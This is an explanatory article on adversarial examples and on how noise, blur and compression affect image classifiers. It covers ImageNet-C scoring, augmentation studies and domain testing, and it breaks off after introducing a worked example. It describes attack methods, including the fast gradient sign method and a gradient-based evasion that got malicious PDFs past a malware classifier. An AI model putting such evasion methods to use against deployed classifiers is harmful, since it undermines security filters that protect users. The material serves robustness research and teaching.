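# Adversarial examples and sensitivity to noise, blur and compression in image classifiers, and whether domain testing catches them

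## What are adversarial examples, corruptions and domain testing?

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat", "truck" or "stop sign". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled pictures rather than following rules written by a programmer. They can do very well on ordinary photographs and still fail when a photograph changes in a way that leaves its content plain to a person. The change may be a *corruption*, an ordinary degradation such as sensor noise, blur or heavy compression that nobody chose in order to cause an error. An *adversarial example* is an input deliberately given a small change to make the classifier wrong, while a person would still give it the original label.

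*Domain testing* roughly means testing a program on inputs that represent the range it should handle. How a classifier treats a picture as a set of numbers determines whether such testing reveals these failures, or whether finding them takes a search for the worst case or a mathematical proof.

### Images, classifiers and decision boundaries

A colour image in a computer is a list of numbers, three for each pixel, giving the intensity of red, green and blue. Files usually store each intensity as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers commonly divide by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1. Much of the research uses two collections of labelled images, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of 32×32-pixel images, each a list of 32×32×3 = 3,072 numbers. ImageNet contains photographs, which researchers often resize to 224×224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers each. Older work also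 uses MNIST, a set of greyscale handwritten digits with 28×28 = 784 numbers each.

Each list can serve as the coordinates of a point in a space with 3,072 or 150,528 dimensions. Altering the image moves the point. The *perturbation* is the pixel-by-pixel difference between the altered image and the original.

A classifier is a function on this space. It takes in the list of numbers and returns one score per class, usually as probabilities that add up to 1, and its answer is the class with the highest score. Between input and output, a neural network multiplies and adds the numbers using a very large set of adjustable values called weights. Training sets the weights by means of a *loss*, a single number that measures how badly the output fits the correct label. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, write the usual choice, the cross-entropy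 loss, as

J(X, y) = −log p(y | X),

where X is the image, y the correct class and p(y | X) the probability that the network assigns to that class. A network that gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.11, and one that gives it 0.1 has a loss of about 2.3.

The *gradient* of the loss measures how fast the loss changes with each number it depends on. To train a network, engineers compute the gradient for the weights and adjust them to lower the loss. They can also hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient for the pixels. This shows whether slightly increasing each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image would raise or lower the loss. Many *attacks*, the algorithms that search for adversarial examples, rely on this information.

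The *decision boundary* is the surface in the space of all images where the classifier's answer changes from one class to another. *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (2024) defines it as where the classifier has equal confidence in two or more classes. If an image is close to the boundary, a small change can be enough to get a different answer. The weights define the boundary only implicitly, and nobody can inspect it directly because the space has thousands of dimensions.

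### Measuring the size of a change

To call a perturbation small, one needs a measure of size, and two are standard. For a perturbation δ with entries δ₁, δ₂, …, δₙ:

- the ℓ2 norm is its Euclidean length, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²);
- the ℓ∞ norm is its largest single entry, ignoring the sign.

A *perturbation budget*, written ε, is the largest perturbation that a test allows in a stated norm. The most common budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. Under that budget, a pixel's red value of 120 can change to anything from 112 to 128, and every other color value in the image can also change by up to 8 at the same time. A red value of 250 can rise only to 255, the top of the scale.

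The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms can rank the same changes in opposite order. If all 3,072 values shift by 8/255, the perturbation has an ℓ2 norm of 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74. If only one value changes, from 0 to 1, the ℓ2 norm is only 1, but the ℓ∞ norm is also 1, about 32 times the 8/255 limit. For an ImageNet image, the uniform shift of 8/255 has an ℓ2 norm of about 12, so ε is hard to interpret without the norm and the image size.

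### What noise, blur and compression do to the numbers

**Gaussian noise** adds a separate random amount to every value, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. The curve's width, σ, sets the strength of the noise. At σ = 0.1, most values move by less than a tenth of the full range, and about one in twenty moves by more than a fifth. The typical ℓ2 length of the noise is σ√n for n values, so it grows with the size of the image. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) give this length as about 5.54 for a CIFAR-10 image at σ = 0.1, three times the longest perturbation allowed by the 8/255 budget.

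**Gaussian blur** replaces each pixel's value with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours, with weights that decrease with distance along a bell curve. For example, a row of pixels with values 100, 100, 200, 200 has a sharp edge in the middle. If each new value is half the old one plus a quarter of each neighbour's, and the row continues unchanged on both sides, the result is 100, 125, 175, 200. The edge becomes a ramp, while the flat areas stay the same. Fine texture fades most because it consists entirely of such jumps.

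**JPEG compression** discards detail by rounding. The encoder first converts the colours into one brightness channel and two colour channels, and often stores the colour channels at lower resolution. It divides each channel into blocks of 8×8 values, then uses the discrete cosine transform to rewrite each block as a sum of 64 fixed wave patterns, from a flat patch to a fine checkerboard. The strength of each pattern is called a *frequency coefficient*. The encoder divides each coefficient by a step size from a table and rounds to a whole number. With a step size of 16, a coefficient of 37 becomes 2.3, rounds to 2, and is restored as 32 when a viewer opens the file. A coefficient of 7 becomes 0.4, rounds to 0, and is lost. Steps are generally larger for the fine patterns, to which human eyes are less sensitive, and a lower quality setting enlarges all of them.

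Blur and JPEG compression at a given setting always produce the same output from the same image, so a test with them averages only over images. Noise differs each time it is added to an image, so a test with noise also averages over random draws.

### Three kinds of accuracy

A hypothetical test of four images shows how much the measures can differ. The tester classifies each image unaltered, then classifies 100 copies of it, each with fresh Gaussian noise, and finally checks whether any perturbation within the budget causes an error.

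| Image | Unaltered | Noisy copies classified correctly | Does an error exist within the budget? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | 100 of 100 | no |
| B | correct | 99 of 100 | yes |
| C | correct | 89 of 100 | yes |
| D | wrong | 4 of 100 | yes |

*Clean accuracy* is the share of unaltered images that the classifier gets right, here 3 out of 4, or 75%. *Accuracy under corruption* is the share of corrupted copies that it gets right, here 292 of 400, or 73%. *Robust accuracy* is the share of images that it gets right under every perturbation within the budget. Only image A meets this condition, so robust accuracy is 25%.

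Image B accounts for much of the gap. Its single failure in 100 barely lowers the average under noise, but it scores zero in robust accuracy if any perturbation within the budget, however rare, causes an error. Ford and colleagues describe the same contrast using the *error set*, all the inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Corruption robustness is the probability that a randomly corrupted image falls outside that set. Adversarial robustness is the probability that a clean image lies farther than ε from the nearest member of it.

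Nobody can try every perturbation, so researchers run attacks and count the images for which the attacks fail. If an attack on the four images found the error near C but missed the one near B, the tester would report a robust accuracy of 50% when the true figure is 25%. Attacks can only overestimate robust accuracy, as Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. In a real case they report, a standard CIFAR-10 network has a clean accuracy of 94.78% but a measured robust accuracy of 0% at 8/255. Because the measurement can't be too low, the true robust accuracy on the tested images must also be 0%.

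### The first reports of adversarial examples

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces research on adversarial examples to work on spam filters in 2004, though many papers date it to the later discovery of the problem in deep networks. Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes to the wording of a spam email could get it past a simple filter while leaving the message readable.

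In 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues developed a general, gradient-based method, described in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (posted online in 2017). They studied classifiers that choose between two classes by comparing a single score with zero. Their algorithm follows the gradient to lower the score in small steps, staying within a set distance of the starting input, until further steps gain almost nothing. It continues after the score crosses zero, because a defender could defeat an input that only just crosses by shifting the threshold slightly. In a demonstration on MNIST, it altered a "3" so that the classifier labelled it a "7", although the altered image only weakly resembled a 7. The total change was capped at 5,000 grey levels, an average of about six per pixel.

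Their main test used malicious PDF files. The classifier counted keywords in each file's structure, and the attacker could add keywords but not remove them. Adding five to ten keywords was almost always enough to evade a linear classifier. The altered file had to still work, but the changes didn't have to be invisible to a human viewer.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported the effect in deep networks and coined the name "adversarial examples". For an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the perturbation r with the smallest ℓ2 norm such that the network assigns x + r to l and all pixel values stay between 0 and 1. Finding the exact minimum is hard, so they used an approximation, which succeeded on every sample they tried in every network they studied. They also took a random selection of pictures that AlexNet, an ImageNet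 network, had classified correctly, and made changes that are hard to see but caused it to label the pictures as ostriches.

Szegedy and colleagues also compared their perturbations with random noise. On MNIST, perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a small network's accuracy to 0%. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. They suggested a possible explanation for how a network can do well on new test images and still have errors so close to them: adversarial inputs are so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, even though one lies near virtually every test image. They said they did not know how often such inputs occur. If this explanation is right, adding more ordinary images to a test set would do little to expose them.

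In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) defined adversarial examples as inputs changed by small but "intentionally worst-case" perturbations.

### Two meanings of domain testing

In software engineering, domain testing is a technique for choosing a few test inputs when there are too many to try them all. *A Domain Strategy for Computer Program Testing* (White and Cohen, 1980) starts from the branches in a conventional program, such as "if A > 5, do this; otherwise, do that". The branches divide the possible inputs into domains, one for each path through the program. If the programmer types ">" where "≥" belongs, the inputs exactly on the border between two domains take the wrong path, so tests should cluster at the borders.

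*Theoretical Foundations of Software Technology* (Chandrasekaran, White and Buttelmann, 1983) reprints a fuller account of the method. For a straight border between two numerical inputs, the tester picks two points on the border and a third point between them, a tiny distance off the border. If the program handles all three correctly, the border can be out of place by no more than that tiny distance. The number of tests grows only in proportion to the number of inputs and conditions. However, the guarantee holds only if someone can judge whether each output is correct and if the correct border is straight. A curved border can require an impractical number of points.

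The current textbook version of domain testing no longer requires reading the program's code. ISTQB's *Certified Tester Advanced Level Syllabus* (2025), from an international body that certifies software testers, defines domain testing as checking that a program behaves as specified on its *equivalence partitions* and at their borders. An equivalence partition is a group of inputs that the program should treat alike. The syllabus gives the example of people taller than 1.29 metres whose weight divided by height squared is at least 30. If heights are recorded to the centimetre, a tester would try heights of 1.29 and 1.30 metres, and ratios of exactly 30 and just below 30. Kaner's *Teaching Domain Testing* describes the technique as stratified sampling. Its simplest example is a field that accepts whole numbers from 0 to 99, which a tester would check with −1, 0, 99 and 100.

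An image classifier has no specified boundary to test, because no specification states which combinations of 3,072 numbers make a cat. Zhu and Bayley (2021) note in *Discovering Boundary Values of Feature-based Machine Learning Classifiers through Exploratory Datamorphic Testing* that a trained classifier's actual boundaries are often unknown too. They search for these boundaries by experiment, collecting pairs of inputs that are a small distance apart but that the classifier labels differently. According to *Smoke Testing for Machine Learning* (2020), it "is not obvious" what boundary-value analysis means for a learning algorithm.

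The other meaning of domain testing is testing on data from the *conditions of use*, the range of scenes, cameras, lighting and image quality in which the classifier has to work. One way is to draw random inputs according to an operational profile, which describes how people use the product. The ISTQB syllabus recommends this for checking that a program serves its users. Another way is to divide the conditions into categories and collect pictures for each. For a car's camera, the categories might be day or night, clear or snowy, and with or without a vehicle ahead. They can also include noise, blur and compression at the levels the camera produces.

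Cheng and Yan (2021), in *Testing Autonomous Systems with Believed Equivalence Refinement*, call such groups "believed" equivalence classes, because experts only expect the system to treat the pictures in a group the same way. Testers may group sunny pictures of a straight road together, then have to split the group when the system misses a white vehicle on a snow-covered road. They also cannot test every combination of options, because fifty categories with two options each give 2⁵⁰ combinations, about a million billion. Instead, they cover every pair or triple of options.

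The edges of these categories are the limits of the conditions the classifier must handle, such as the dimmest light or the strongest compression. Images at these limits are not necessarily near the classifier's decision boundary, and a bright, sharp image from the middle of the range may be very close to it.

"Domain testing" is not a standard term in machine learning. Researchers in that field talk about test sets, corruption benchmarks and distribution shift, and they mostly use "domain" to mean a source or style of data, such as photographs or sketches. In both engineering senses of domain testing, the tester usually chooses inputs based on a specification, a program's code or a description of how the program is used, whereas an attacker chooses each input for its effect on one particular classifier.

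## How far do noise, blur and compression lower accuracy, and does training on them help?

### An early test of image quality

Engineers commonly train and test image classifiers on clean, sharp photographs. In *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*, Dodge and Karam (2016) tested four networks on degraded ones. They took 10,000 ImageNet images, ten from each of the 1,000 classes, and made copies with varying levels of five distortions: Gaussian noise, Gaussian blur, reduced contrast, JPEG compression and JPEG2000 compression. The networks had been trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs and included a version of AlexNet and the deeper VGG-16 and GoogLeNet.

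Blur and noise lowered accuracy the most. Even moderate blur sharply reduced the accuracy of all four networks. In one example, a network correctly classified a photograph of a Persian cat but labelled it "toy poodle" after a blur with a standard deviation of two pixels. Noise had a similar effect, though the accuracy of VGG-16 and GoogLeNet fell more slowly than that of the other two. At a noise standard deviation of 90 on the 0-to-255 scale, average accuracy was below 20%, although Dodge and Karam judged that a person could still easily recognise the pictures.

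Compression lowered accuracy much less. JPEG quality settings run up to 100, and accuracy hardly changed between 100 and 20. It began to fall only below about 10, a setting few people would choose for a photograph. Reduced contrast also had little effect.

Dodge and Karam also compared how blur and noise in the cat picture changed the outputs of VGG-16's first and last convolutional layers. These layers slide small filters across their input to pick out patterns. Blur changed the first layer's outputs only slightly, but the difference grew through the network and was large by the last layer. Noise is fine-grained, so it directly activated many of the first layer's filters. The last layer's outputs no longer looked noisy, but they were very different from those for the original picture.

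That example was a single photograph, but *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) reports a similar pattern from a systematic measurement. Under both Gaussian noise and fog, stable features become scarcer in the deeper layers.

### ImageNet-C and its score

Dodge and Karam chose their own distortions and strengths, and so did other groups, which made results hard to compare. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced a standard test, ImageNet-C. It applies 15 corruptions to the ImageNet validation images, each at five severities, for 75 versions in all. The corruptions fall into four groups:

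- noise: Gaussian, shot (from the discrete nature of light) and impulse (scattered pixels with extreme values);
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom;
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness;
- digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

The ImageNet-C rules allow training on other distortions but discourage training on these 15, because the benchmark is meant to measure how well a network handles corruptions it was not trained on. Hendrycks and Dietterich supply four extra corruptions for tuning, one per group. They also made a smaller version, CIFAR-10-C. ImageNet-C stores its images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so images in the Gaussian noise set also have slight compression damage.

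Some corruptions are much harder than others, so the score compares each network with AlexNet. Let E(s, c) be the share of images that a network gets wrong under corruption c at severity s, and A(s, c) the same share for AlexNet. The *corruption error* is

CE(c) = [E(1, c) + E(2, c) + … + E(5, c)] / [A(1, c) + A(2, c) + … + A(5, c)].

The *mean corruption error*, or mCE, is the average of CE over the 15 corruptions. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100% by definition.

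If a network gets 40%, 55%, 70%, 85% and 95% of images wrong at the five severities of Gaussian noise, its errors add up to 345. AlexNet's average error under Gaussian noise is 88.6%, so its five errors add up to 443. The network's corruption error for Gaussian noise is 345/443, or about 78%. The mCE is the average of the corruption errors for all 15 corruptions.

In the original tests, VGG-19 had an mCE of 88.9% and ResNet-50, which became the usual reference network, had 76.7%. The best result was 62.2%, from the larger ResNeXt-101. These are not the shares of images that the networks got wrong. Multiplying ResNet-50's corruption errors by AlexNet's average errors recovers those shares approximately:

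| Corruption | AlexNet's average error | ResNet-50's corruption error | ResNet-50's average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 88.6% | 80% | about 71% |
| Defocus blur | 82.0% | 75% | about 62% |
| Glass blur | 82.6% | 89% | about 74% |
| JPEG compression | 60.7% | 77% | about 47% |
| Brightness | 56.5% | 57% | about 32% |

On unaltered images, ResNet-50 got 23.9% wrong. Noise therefore roughly tripled its errors and JPEG compression about doubled them.

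Hendrycks and Dietterich also tested whether newer networks lost less accuracy than AlexNet or only had higher accuracy on clean images. Gaussian noise raised AlexNet's error by 45 points, from 43.5% to 88.6%, and ResNet-50's by 47 points, from 23.9% to about 71%. ResNet-50's rise was therefore about 104% of AlexNet's, and averaging such ratios over all 15 corruptions gives the *relative* mCE. ResNet-50's was 105.0%, so its better mCE came from its better clean accuracy. Some larger networks did lose less accuracy than AlexNet, including ResNeXt-101, which had a relative mCE of 80.1%.

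Hendrycks and Dietterich found that running a standard denoising program on the images before ResNet-50 classified them worsened its mean corruption error (mCE) from 76.7% to 82.1%. They think the program also removed fine detail from images that had little or no noise.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

The best current image networks learn from far more pictures than ImageNet contains. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a network that learns general visual features from unlabelled images, and reports that it was the most robust on ImageNet-C of the networks it compares. But large collections of ordinary photographs include noisy, blurred and heavily compressed ones, so ImageNet-C may no longer show how these networks handle kinds of damage they didn't see in training.

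Smaller networks still lose a lot of accuracy. *Later Is Better* (2026) tests two small vision transformers, DeiT-S and ViT-S, in versions that save computation by processing fewer image patches. On ten corruptions chosen to be unlike those in ImageNet-C, at the highest severity, average accuracy was 47% to 51%. On another set of twelve, ImageNet-3DCC, it was 41% to 43%. Accuracy varied widely between corruptions. It was 50% to 55% under blue noise, a fine-grained kind of noise, but only 15% to 17% under bit errors.

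*Mint* (2025), a paper about adjusting CLIP to corrupted images as they arrive, gives separate figures for noise, blur and compression. CLIP is a network that learns to match pictures with captions and can classify a picture by choosing the class name that fits it best. On CIFAR-10-C, one of the smaller CLIP versions scored 57.9% under Gaussian noise, 76.2% under defocus blur and 63.3% under JPEG compression, compared with 86.4% under changed brightness. JPEG did much more harm here than in Dodge and Karam's tests, perhaps partly because CIFAR-10 pictures are so small that a single 8×8 JPEG block covers a sixteenth of one.

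*Multimodal models* take in both images and text, and most tests of them involve answering questions about a picture rather than giving it a class label. The 2026 results below come from small open models, with 14 billion parameters or fewer where the papers report a size.

**Blur** usually lowers accuracy more than noise or compression does. *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) tests a version of the open model LLaVA at the middle severity. The model scored lower under blur than under noise, weather or digital corruptions (the group that includes JPEG) on all six question sets with published figures at that severity. On VQAv2, a widely used set of questions about photographs, it scored 69.8% under blur, 73.3% under noise and 74.5% under digital corruptions.

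*VLM-RobustBench* (2026) ranks a longer list of distortions by how much they lower scores on MMMU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions with images. Zoom blur at high severity lowered InternVL3.5-8B's score by 12.3 points and Gemma3-12B's by 9.9. Neither noise nor JPEG compression was among the five most harmful distortions for either model at any severity. Greater severity did not always do more harm. Glass blur lowered Gemma3-12B's score by 8.9 points at the low setting and 4.6 at the middle one.

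Mild blur sometimes lowers accuracy only slightly. In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, Erol (2026) blurred 100 images about which two compact models had both answered correctly, and each model then got three wrong. A sample this small can't rule out a moderate difference between the models. Erol also cites a study of 84 CLIP models by Tu and colleagues, in which sensitivity to blur depended strongly on the design of the part of the network that processes the image.

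**Noise** does less harm to these models than blur at low and middle strengths. *Beyond Feature Fidelity* (2026) tests a multimodal model on GQA, another set of questions about photographs, at three severities. Accuracy fell from 59.3% to 58.3% under Gaussian noise and from 59.3% to 55.3% under Gaussian blur between the mildest and strongest severities.

**Compression** had no clear effect over the same range. Accuracy was 57.6% at the mildest JPEG setting and 58.1% at the strongest. These figures cover only corrupted images, so they measure how accuracy changes with severity but not how much it drops from clean images.

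A wrong answer does more damage when the model states it with high confidence. *Know What You do Not Know* (Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro, 2025) tested GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus, all now old, by asking them questions about corrupted pictures and how sure they were of their answers. GPT-4V correctly spotted a tag on a sheep's ear with 95% confidence. With moderate noise added, it answered with the same confidence that there was nothing unusual. On 36 easy questions, accuracy fell slightly as the corruption grew stronger, while stated confidence stayed fairly stable. The gap between confidence and accuracy widened most clearly under Gaussian noise. On 29 harder questions, it widened under blur and JPEG compression as well.

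### Training on one corruption and testing on another

The obvious remedy is to add corrupted images to the training set. This is a form of *data augmentation*, which means randomly altering training images so the network learns from more variety. In 2016, Dodge and Karam suggested this remedy but worried that it might lower accuracy on good images. It remains a dominant approach, and *Suppress and Diversify* describes its benefit as consistent. Testers also need to know whether it helps with corruptions missing from the training set, because nobody can list every kind of damage a camera will produce.

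Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch to sort photographs into 16 everyday classes, such as dog, car and chair. Random guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. Networks trained on a single distortion were more accurate on that distortion than human volunteers. On other distortions, the training sometimes raised accuracy a little and sometimes lowered it.

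In the most striking failure, a network trained on either salt-and-pepper noise or uniform noise stayed close to chance accuracy on the other, though the two look much alike to a person. Salt-and-pepper noise turns randomly chosen pixels black or white. Uniform noise shifts every pixel by a random amount, with every amount in a fixed range equally likely.

Geirhos and colleagues then trained two networks, each on a mixture of eight image types that included one of two similar-looking noises and left out the other. Both networks reached high accuracy on everything in their mixture. On the missing noise they scored about 11% to 14%, while a network trained on that noise scored above 70%. Training on the similar noise and seven other image types had therefore given them almost no protection against the missing one.

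### Explaining gains and losses by frequency

Ford and colleagues found that training on noise improved accuracy under noise and many kinds of blur but lowered it under fog and reduced contrast. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples, had the same side effect. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues proposed an explanation in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019).

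A Fourier transform rewrites a whole image as a sum of waves, much as JPEG does for each small block. Low-frequency waves carry the broad areas of light and dark, and high-frequency waves carry the fine detail. Most of the strength of a natural photograph is in the low frequencies. Gaussian noise has equal strength at all frequencies, so it swamps the fine detail long before the broad areas. Blur mainly removes the high frequencies. Fog and reduced contrast mainly affect the low ones.

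According to Yin and colleagues, a network that trains on noisy images learns to rely less on fine detail and more on the broad areas. That helps when a corruption damages fine detail and hurts when it damages the broad areas. Their accuracy figures for CIFAR-10 networks, averaged over the five severities, mostly fit:

| Test images | Ordinary training | Training with Gaussian noise | AutoAugment |
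|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.3% | 93.7% | 96.9% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 78.3% |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 79.1% | 88.4% |
| Motion blur | 80.8% | 77.2% | 84.9% |
| JPEG compression | 80.1% | 90.8% | 81.4% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 94.6% |
| Reduced contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 95.3% |

Training with Gaussian noise raised accuracy under JPEG compression by nearly 11 points, although the network had not trained on specially compressed images, but lowered it by 25 points under reduced contrast. Accuracy also fell slightly under motion blur, an exception among corruptions that remove fine detail. The pattern was similar on ImageNet, though some gains were smaller. Noise training raised accuracy from 66.3% to 70.0% under JPEG compression and from 50.2% to 52.9% under defocus blur, and lowered it from 44.5% to 35.8% under reduced contrast.

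Accuracy tables alone can't show that frequency is the cause, so Yin and colleagues also varied it directly. They added one wave at a time to CIFAR-10 images, always with an ℓ2 norm of 4, and recorded how often each network failed. The ordinary network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The noise-trained network was far less sensitive to high frequencies but somewhat more sensitive to the lowest. They then repeated the comparison using random noise filtered to certain frequencies, again with a fixed norm. When the noise contained only the very lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the noise-trained one.

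The frequency explanation failed an important test. Yin and colleagues trained a network on noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog, which should protect against fog if frequency is all that matters. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy under the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore fine detail without losing much, but cannot ignore the low frequencies because those hold most of the picture. The explanation is therefore useful for predicting how noise training affects fine-grained damage, but a poor basis for designing training that protects against fog or lost contrast.

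Later work by Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, supports the basic idea. They measured frequency sensitivity from a network's gradients and found that networks are consistently sensitive to particular frequencies, though these vary with the training images, the training method and the network's design. Training that deliberately changed these sensitivities improved accuracy on robustness tests.

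The last column of the table shows a broader remedy, AutoAugment, which is a learned mixture of image transformations originally tuned for accuracy on clean images. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast changes because the CIFAR-10-C benchmark includes them. AutoAugment still had the highest average accuracy over all the CIFAR-10-C corruptions, at 86%, compared with 83% for noise training and 77% for ordinary training. It did worse than ordinary training only on pixelation.

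Yin and colleagues also ran a leave-one-out test, with very different results from that of Geirhos and colleagues. They trained on all the corruptions but one, at the same severity as the test, and measured accuracy on the one left out. Accuracy under impulse noise, which resembles salt-and-pepper noise, was 90.2%, compared with 54.3% for ordinary training, though the training set still contained shot noise and speckle noise. The two experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the reason. For example, Geirhos and colleagues used larger photographs and added their uniform noise only after removing colour and cutting the contrast to 30%. Together, the experiments show that the benefit of training on some kinds of noise can carry over to another kind almost completely or hardly at all, and that we can't predict which just because they are all called noise.

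### Corruptions unlike the training images

In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) looked for something that does predict it. In a simple first case, networks trained on overlaid copies of shifted or rotated images did much better under motion blur, although no training image contained motion blur. Overlaid, shifted copies of a picture look like a blur, so the networks had in effect trained on one. Overlaid colour changes gave no benefit.

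To measure such resemblance, Mintun and colleagues used a network with ordinary training. They ran a set of images through it before and after a transformation t and averaged the change in the outputs of its last hidden layer. Call this average f(t). The distance between a training scheme and a corruption is then

d = min over a of ‖f(a) − f̄(c)‖,

where a runs over a large sample of the transformations that the scheme produces, and f̄(c) is the average for the corruption. Only the nearest transformation counts. They chose this measure because networks seem to need only a few relevant examples. When they trained a network on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, its error under impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained any.

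Mintun and colleagues compared 512 training schemes on CIFAR-10-C. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, schemes closer to the corruption tended to give lower error, with a rank correlation above 0.6. This measure of closeness also explains a surprising result from Yin and colleagues, where training with Gaussian noise raised accuracy under glass blur from 57% to 80%. Glass blur shuffles nearby pixels at random, so it affects a network more like noise than blur.

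If resemblance explains the gains, then a good ImageNet-C score may partly reflect training transformations that happen to look like ImageNet-C. Mintun and colleagues built 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least like those in ImageNet-C. They set the severities so that a ResNet-50 with ordinary training found the new set about as hard as the old one. Then they tested networks that had used well-known augmentation schemes:

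| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on the ten dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% |
| AugMix (several simple transformations combined) | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% |

On the new set of corruptions, Patch Gaussian's advantage over ordinary training shrank from about nine points to one. The broader schemes kept more of their advantage, with AugMix still about five points ahead and DeepAugment combined with AugMix about nine. Five networks that did not depend mainly on augmentation showed no consistent decline on the new set, so the new corruptions were probably not simply harder.

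Testing on a list of corruptions therefore gives good evidence about how a classifier handles those corruptions and similar ones, but much weaker evidence about others. Leaving the exact test corruptions out of the training set is also not enough to keep a test fair, because training on a similar corruption can have almost the same effect as training on the test corruption itself. Mintun and colleagues recommend keeping a separate set of dissimilar corruptions for the final test, just as researchers keep a separate set of images.

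Results for multimodal models are more encouraging, though the gains are small. *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* adds a denoising task to the training of LLaVA. At the middle severity, VQAv2 accuracy rose by 1.2 points under noise, 1.4 under blur, 1.3 under weather and 1.7 under digital corruptions, so the benefit of this training extended beyond noise to the other corruptions.

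### From synthetic corruptions to natural changes

A program makes all these corruptions by altering existing photographs. In use, images also vary because people use different cameras and shoot in different places and from different angles. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested whether networks that stay accurate on corrupted images also stay accurate when the photographs themselves differ in these ways. They ran 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions, including 38 corruptions and several sets of new, unmodified photographs.

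More accurate networks tend to do better on any test, so Taori and colleagues first corrected for accuracy on the standard ImageNet test. They plotted ordinary networks' accuracy on that test against their accuracy on each new test set and fitted a curve. A network's *effective robustness* is its accuracy on the new set minus the accuracy the curve predicts. If ordinary networks that score 80% on the standard test usually score 70% on the new photographs, a network that scores 80% on the standard test and 73% on the new photographs has an effective robustness of three percentage points.

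Many networks had substantial effective robustness to corruptions, but few had any on ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected in the same way as the original test set. The correlation between the two kinds of robustness was only 0.24. Robustness to some individual corruptions, such as Gaussian blur and changed brightness, was a better predictor of robustness to new photographs, but training on those corruptions did not produce that robustness. Better scores under noise, blur and compression are therefore useful where a camera produces that damage, but they are weak evidence of how well a classifier will perform in a new place or from a new camera angle.

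Results are better for some other natural changes. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects, Taori and colleagues found that DeepAugment with AugMix had an effective robustness of 11.2 points. Mintun and colleagues suggest that such results conflict because training on synthetic changes may help only with natural changes that resemble them.

Training on larger and more varied collections of images was the only approach that helped across several natural changes, but it worked unevenly. In the best case, it reduced the loss of accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points. One network trained on 300 million images showed no benefit.

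Later results favour large-scale training more strongly. Besides its leading result on ImageNet-C, *DINOv3* reports gains over its predecessor, DINOv2, of 10 points on ImageNet-R and 13 on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in varied scenes. The two networks differ in more than their training images, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the data.

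## How is an adversarial example made, and does it survive noise, blur or compression?

The standard attacks all use the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which an attacker with access to the classifier's weights can compute. They differ mainly in how often they compute the gradient and how they use it. Passing the altered image through a camera or a JPEG encoder before it reaches the classifier can make the attack fail.

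### The fast gradient sign method

The simplest attack takes a single step. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced it as the *fast gradient sign method*, or FGSM:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y)).

Here ∇ₓJ(x, y) is the gradient of the loss for image x and correct class y, with one entry per pixel value. The sign function reduces each entry to +1 or −1, so every pixel value moves by exactly ε in the direction that would raise the loss. The program then sets any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1.

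One gradient computation per image is often enough to make an adversarial example. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues made a neural network misclassify 89.4% of the images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong predictions. This change is visible, but people can still read the digits because they are almost pure black and white. On a photograph of a panda, an ε of 0.007, less than two levels on the 0–255 brightness scale, changed GoogLeNet's classification to "gibbon".

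*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that FGSM is meant to be fast and does not look for the smallest perturbation that works. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) lists several variants, including one that uses the gradient itself instead of its sign, so some pixels change much more than others.

### A worked example with four pixels

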